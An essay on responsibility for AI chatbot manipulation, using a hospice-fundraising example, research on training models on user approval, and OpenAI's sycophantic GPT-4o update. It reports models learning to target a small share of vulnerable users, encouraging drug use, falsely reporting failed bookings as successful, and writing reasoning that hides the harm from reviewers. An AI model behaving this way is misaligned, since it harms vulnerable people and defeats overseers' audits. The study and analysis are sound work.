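Suppose a developer trains a model and the hospice charity uses it to talk to donors. The developer knows what the training rewarded and can run experiments. Large developers can clearly test for manipulative tactics and for their effects on people. Google published some results on harmful manipulation alongside its Gemini 3 Pro model, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* later described them more fully. But the developer may not know that a hospice is using its model, let alone that one of the donors has just lost her husband.

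The charity usually can't see how the developer trained the model, but it knows its donors. Many people give to a hospice because someone close to them died there, so the charity has much better reason than the developer to expect the chatbot to talk to grieving people. It can also read the conversations and see which donors ask for their money back.

An ordinary user can control a chatbot too, by telling it what to write to someone else. Suppose Priya asks a chatbot to draft a message asking her brother for a loan, and the draft mentions that he missed their mother's last birthday. Priya knows nothing about the model's training, but she knows her brother and can read the draft before she sends it, so she is in the best position to foresee how this message will affect him.

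People don't always use that opportunity. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It found a group of about 50 in which users had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that the chatbot had drafted or coached. Many of these users regretted it almost immediately because the messages didn't sound like them.

Developers, deployers and users can often learn more by asking each other. If the developer told the charity that it had rewarded the model for bringing in large gifts, the charity would know which conversations to worry about. What a controller could reasonably have foreseen should therefore include the answers to questions it ought to have asked.

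### A chatbot trained on approval

Users who talk to a chatbot on their own behalf are its targets, not its controllers, but their ratings may help train it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this training can do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to other language models, which played users and rated its replies. The researchers treated the highest-rated conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated as a thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

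The experiment covered four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations:

- In conversations that resembled therapy, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use.
- When users asked the model to book a ticket, its booking tool failed, but they couldn't see the error.
- Users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time asked for advice.
- Users with strong political views asked questions that revealed them.

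When every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned that behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

Williams and colleagues then returned to the therapy setting and made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful influence could win their approval. The rest approved of sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The background information described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which may have made them too easy to identify, but the result held when the researchers removed this description.

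Ordinary precautions had limited success. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing in safety training improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk people out of making them. Reading the model's written reasoning wouldn't reliably have alerted a developer either, because the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

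The researchers simulated these users and decided what they would reward, so the 2 per cent is an experimental setting, not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. The experiment still gives developers good reason to expect that training on approval can produce manipulation aimed at a minority, and that average test scores may not reveal it. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

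In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and on simulated social media a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, so a controller can't rely on such instructions to keep a model honest.

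Sharma and colleagues also studied real users, using language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 by their potential to distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave the flagged ones a thumbs-up more often than average.

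So real approval can reward replies that may mislead people, as the simulated approval did. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential to mislead, and many users had asked for the validation they received. Their results don't show that Claude manipulated these users or that training on ratings caused the pattern.

### How many conversations to read

Suppose the hospice charity's chatbot manipulates donors in 2 per cent of its conversations. The charity doesn't know this, and asks someone to read a random sample of 100 conversations. If she recognises every manipulative conversation, the chance that she finds none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If she recognises only one in four, each conversation has a 0.5 per cent chance of alerting her, and the chance that she finds none is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent.

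| Conversations read | Chance of missing the problem if she recognises every case | Chance if she recognises one case in four |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 61% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 22% |
| 600 | Less than 0.001% | 5% |

A careful reviewer could easily miss three cases in four. The story about the man who died in pain is true, and it looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that the donor has just lost her husband. If knowing the donors' circumstances allowed the reviewer to recognise every case, the risk of missing the problem entirely in 100 conversations would fall from 61 to 13 per cent, a bigger improvement than she would get from reading three times as many conversations.

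Reviewers can also find manipulation with less reading if they choose conversations where it is more likely. Suppose one in five of the conversations that end in an unusually large gift is manipulative. A reviewer who recognises one manipulative conversation in four would have a 21 per cent chance of missing the problem after reading 30 of these large-gift conversations, about the same as after reading 300 conversations at random.

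Real rates may be much lower than 2 per cent. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, even a perfect reviewer would have to read about 3,900 random conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one such case. She would need only 36 for the same chance if she read only conversations about relationships and counted moderate cases as well as severe ones.

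A reasonable charity shouldn't be satisfied with an audit in which someone who knows nothing about the donors reads 100 random conversations, because it would probably miss the problem. Reading 300 conversations at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which isn't much to ask if the chatbot talks to 10,000 donors a year and manipulates 2 per cent of them, or 200 people. Even a tiny charity can spend five hours reading 30 well-chosen conversations. It could also ring a few donors a week later and ask whether they are still glad they gave, which might reveal harm that the transcripts don't.

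A developer with millions of users and a research department owes much more than this. It can run experiments before a release and check again after every update. It can also train some models on approval and others without it to see what difference that training makes.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

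Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Despite the testers' concerns, the company launched the update because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

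The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the chatbot daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

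The people who approved the launch were closer to recklessness if they knew about the warning and went ahead, and closer to negligence if they heard only that the model felt slightly off. On either account, they may not have foreseen how strong the effect would be.

The claim that nobody could have foreseen sycophancy at all is much harder to defend. OpenAI admits that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave had a section against sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

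Even so, this evidence doesn't show that OpenAI manipulated its users. Many users noticed the flattery at once and complained, and a sycophantic reply doesn't always damage anyone's reasoning. A chatbot influences a user by a defective route if it praises her hopeless business plan until she invests her savings, but calling her poem lovely may only annoy her. "Careless" seems a better description of the launch, at least on OpenAI's own account.

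After that, OpenAI could no longer claim ignorance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored was also too sycophantic, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said as much about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. Restoring it may have been defensible for a short time, but the company knew about the general kind of effect when it did so.

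### What later controllers can be expected to know

After OpenAI published its explanation, any developer training a chatbot on ratings, even one that hadn't made the same mistake, should have known that rewarding approval can encourage flattery and that a successful A/B test doesn't rule this out.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to score flattery highly. They compare this to the flattery problem in ChatGPT. They concluded that predictions like these should not be directly optimized with reinforcement learning, and used them only as an additional score when choosing training examples.

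OpenAI's explanation can't have guided most of this work, because Meta deployed the last of these versions in April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update. But when Nie and colleagues published their report in March 2026, they could treat the problem as established. A developer who reads both accounts now has evidence from two companies that ratings can reward flattery.

Meta's developers still set out to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions they released to the public did so. The largest increase in depth of engagement was 19.4 per cent. People may simply have enjoyed the conversations more, so this doesn't show that the characters clouded anyone's judgement. But developers who avoid one bad reward still have a more general incentive to increase engagement, and a reasonable developer would keep checking how the extra engagement arises.

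Published findings also affect how much reassurance an audit can give. Suppose that, before the findings appeared, a reasonable charity would have seen a 10 per cent chance that its chatbot manipulated 2 per cent of donors and a 90 per cent chance that it manipulated none. After they appeared, it might raise the 10 per cent to 50 per cent. A reviewer who recognises one case in four then reads 100 random conversations and finds no manipulation. The charity should now put the chance at about 6 per cent if it started at 10 per cent, but at about 38 per cent if it started at 50 per cent.

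If we apply the earlier threshold of 25 per cent to the claim that the chatbot manipulates some donors, the clean audit that was enough before the findings is no longer enough after them. If the better-informed charity read 300 conversations and found no manipulation, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true would fall to about 18 per cent, which is below the threshold.

How soon a controller should know about an incident depends on who the controller is. A developer should follow research on the training methods it uses. We can't expect a hospice to read machine-learning papers, but it should notice a scandal that has been in the newspapers for weeks and ask its supplier whether the same thing could happen to its donors.

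### Who manipulated the widow?

Suppose the developer trained the charity's chatbot to bring in donations, and the chatbot learned to tell grieving people the hospice story. It tells the widow this story, with the same result as before, and nobody at the charity has read the message.

A strict knowledge condition, if it requires foresight of the particular effect, implies that nobody manipulated her. No human foresaw what this story would do to this woman, and the chatbot may have had no expectation about her reasoning. That conclusion may well be right about the first charity to use such a system. As a general answer it is too lenient, because a charity could then avoid the charge of manipulation by replacing its fundraisers with software that sends the same messages.

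Another possible answer is that the system manipulated her. This fits the account from Pepp and colleagues, since the chatbot tells the story partly because the story clouds people's judgement. Under a knowledge condition, the answer depends on whether the chatbot has an expectation about how the story works and uses that expectation. Even if it does, the charity and the developer still have to answer for what they did. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, even when those systems behave unpredictably and can be described as having intentions.

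The third answer is that the controller manipulated her, because it could foresee the general kind of effect even though it couldn't foresee the particular message. A swindler who posts 10,000 letters doesn't know who will believe him, and his chance of success with any one person may be far below 2 per cent, but he still defrauds everyone who sends him money. So a manipulator doesn't need to foresee which person he will affect.

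But the swindler knows what his letters say. A closer comparison is a sales manager who pays his staff only by commission and tells them he doesn't care how they sell. If they use guilt trips, he is partly responsible, but we would normally say his staff manipulated the customers. When a chatbot does the selling, there may be no person besides the manager who could count as the manipulator.

Gervais and Nay would fill this legal gap by attributing what AI systems do to the people or companies behind them. They point out that agency law already binds people to acts by their agents that they neither foresaw nor wanted. This is a sensible way to decide who pays, but it doesn't establish who manipulated the widow.

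General foresight also seems too easy to establish, since any charity that rings enough donors can foresee that its story will cloud some people's judgement, even if it chose the story for good reasons. The chatbot case is worse because the system has learned to pick out those people and raises more money by doing so. If the charity knows this and keeps using the chatbot for the money, it can fairly be said to manipulate its donors, but if it merely ought to have known, it is more accurate to say that it carelessly exposed them to a manipulative system.

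The fourth answer is that the chatbot and the charity manipulated the widow together. The chatbot chose her and the story, while the charity supplied the goal and could foresee the kind of effect the story would have. This answer describes what happened better than the others do, and it doesn't require the chatbot to understand grief. The case also resembles that of the manager who removed deaths from the donor files, because the manager knew what would happen but left the calls to people who didn't.

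However, we can't just add up what everyone involved knew. The developer may know that it rewarded large gifts, and the charity may know that many of its donors are grieving, but neither fact alone is very alarming. It is reasonable to count the combined evidence against them if they could easily have shared this information. But if they had no reason to share it, the joint answer would treat two parties who each acted reasonably as a manipulator. The joint answer explains how the influence came about, but whether to accuse anyone of manipulation still depends on what at least one controller knew or could have put together.

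### Refusing to look

Suppose three widows ask the charity for their money back, and the director tells the supplier to stop sending him the chatbot's transcripts because he suspects what they contain and doesn't want to know. This is wilful ignorance, like the fundraiser's unopened file, and it seems right to treat him as a manipulator if he keeps the chatbot running for the donations. A director who has never thought of reading the transcripts is careless rather than wilfully ignorant.

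In a large company, it is harder to tell whether people avoided finding something out or merely overlooked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation in ChatGPT, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. This doesn't show wilful ignorance, since a company may have other priorities or worry about users' privacy. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, which someone determined to stay ignorant would not have done.

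Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks. Some of the harm, she said, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her statement is good evidence that someone at OpenAI foresaw this general kind of effect, but it doesn't establish that the people who approved the GPT-4o update did, or that anyone withheld the warning from them.

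Controllers can also stay ignorant by keeping outsiders from studying their systems. Carroll and colleagues note that monitoring a deployed recommender system is difficult without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the findings might damage their reputation. Protecting users' privacy is a legitimate reason to refuse. But a company that refuses because it suspects what researchers would find is in the same position as the charity's director.

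A duty to investigate might turn the knowledge condition into strict liability, under which controllers are responsible for any manipulation, however careful they were. After a chatbot has harmed someone, it is easy to say that a better audit would have found the problem. Gervais and Nay mention a similar worry about criminal law, where regulators may struggle to deal with harm from autonomous systems without "collapsing culpability into strict liability".

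A duty to audit differs from strict liability if we judge an audit by what the controller knew beforehand. Suppose two charities use the same chatbot and each reads 300 random conversations, with reviewers who recognise one case of manipulation in four. One finds the problem and fixes it. The other misses it, as 22 per cent of such charities would, and goes on using the chatbot. If 300 conversations was a reasonable number to require, the second charity has done its duty and the knowledge condition excuses it, though strict liability would not.

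The objection is stronger for very large companies. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, at the rate that Sharma and colleagues found. A developer on this scale can be certain that its system will mislead some people, whatever it does. Requiring that it could have foreseen this kind of effect therefore excludes no developer of this size, just as the requirement excluded nothing in the case of Petrov's butler. It is more useful to ask whether the company took reasonable precautions and whether it kept a harmful behaviour because it was profitable.

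Strict liability may still be a good rule for refunds. The charity could refund any donor who regrets a gift within a month, without investigating what anyone foresaw or admitting manipulation. If most refund requests came from people who had recently lost someone, the charity would also know to review its conversations with grieving donors next.
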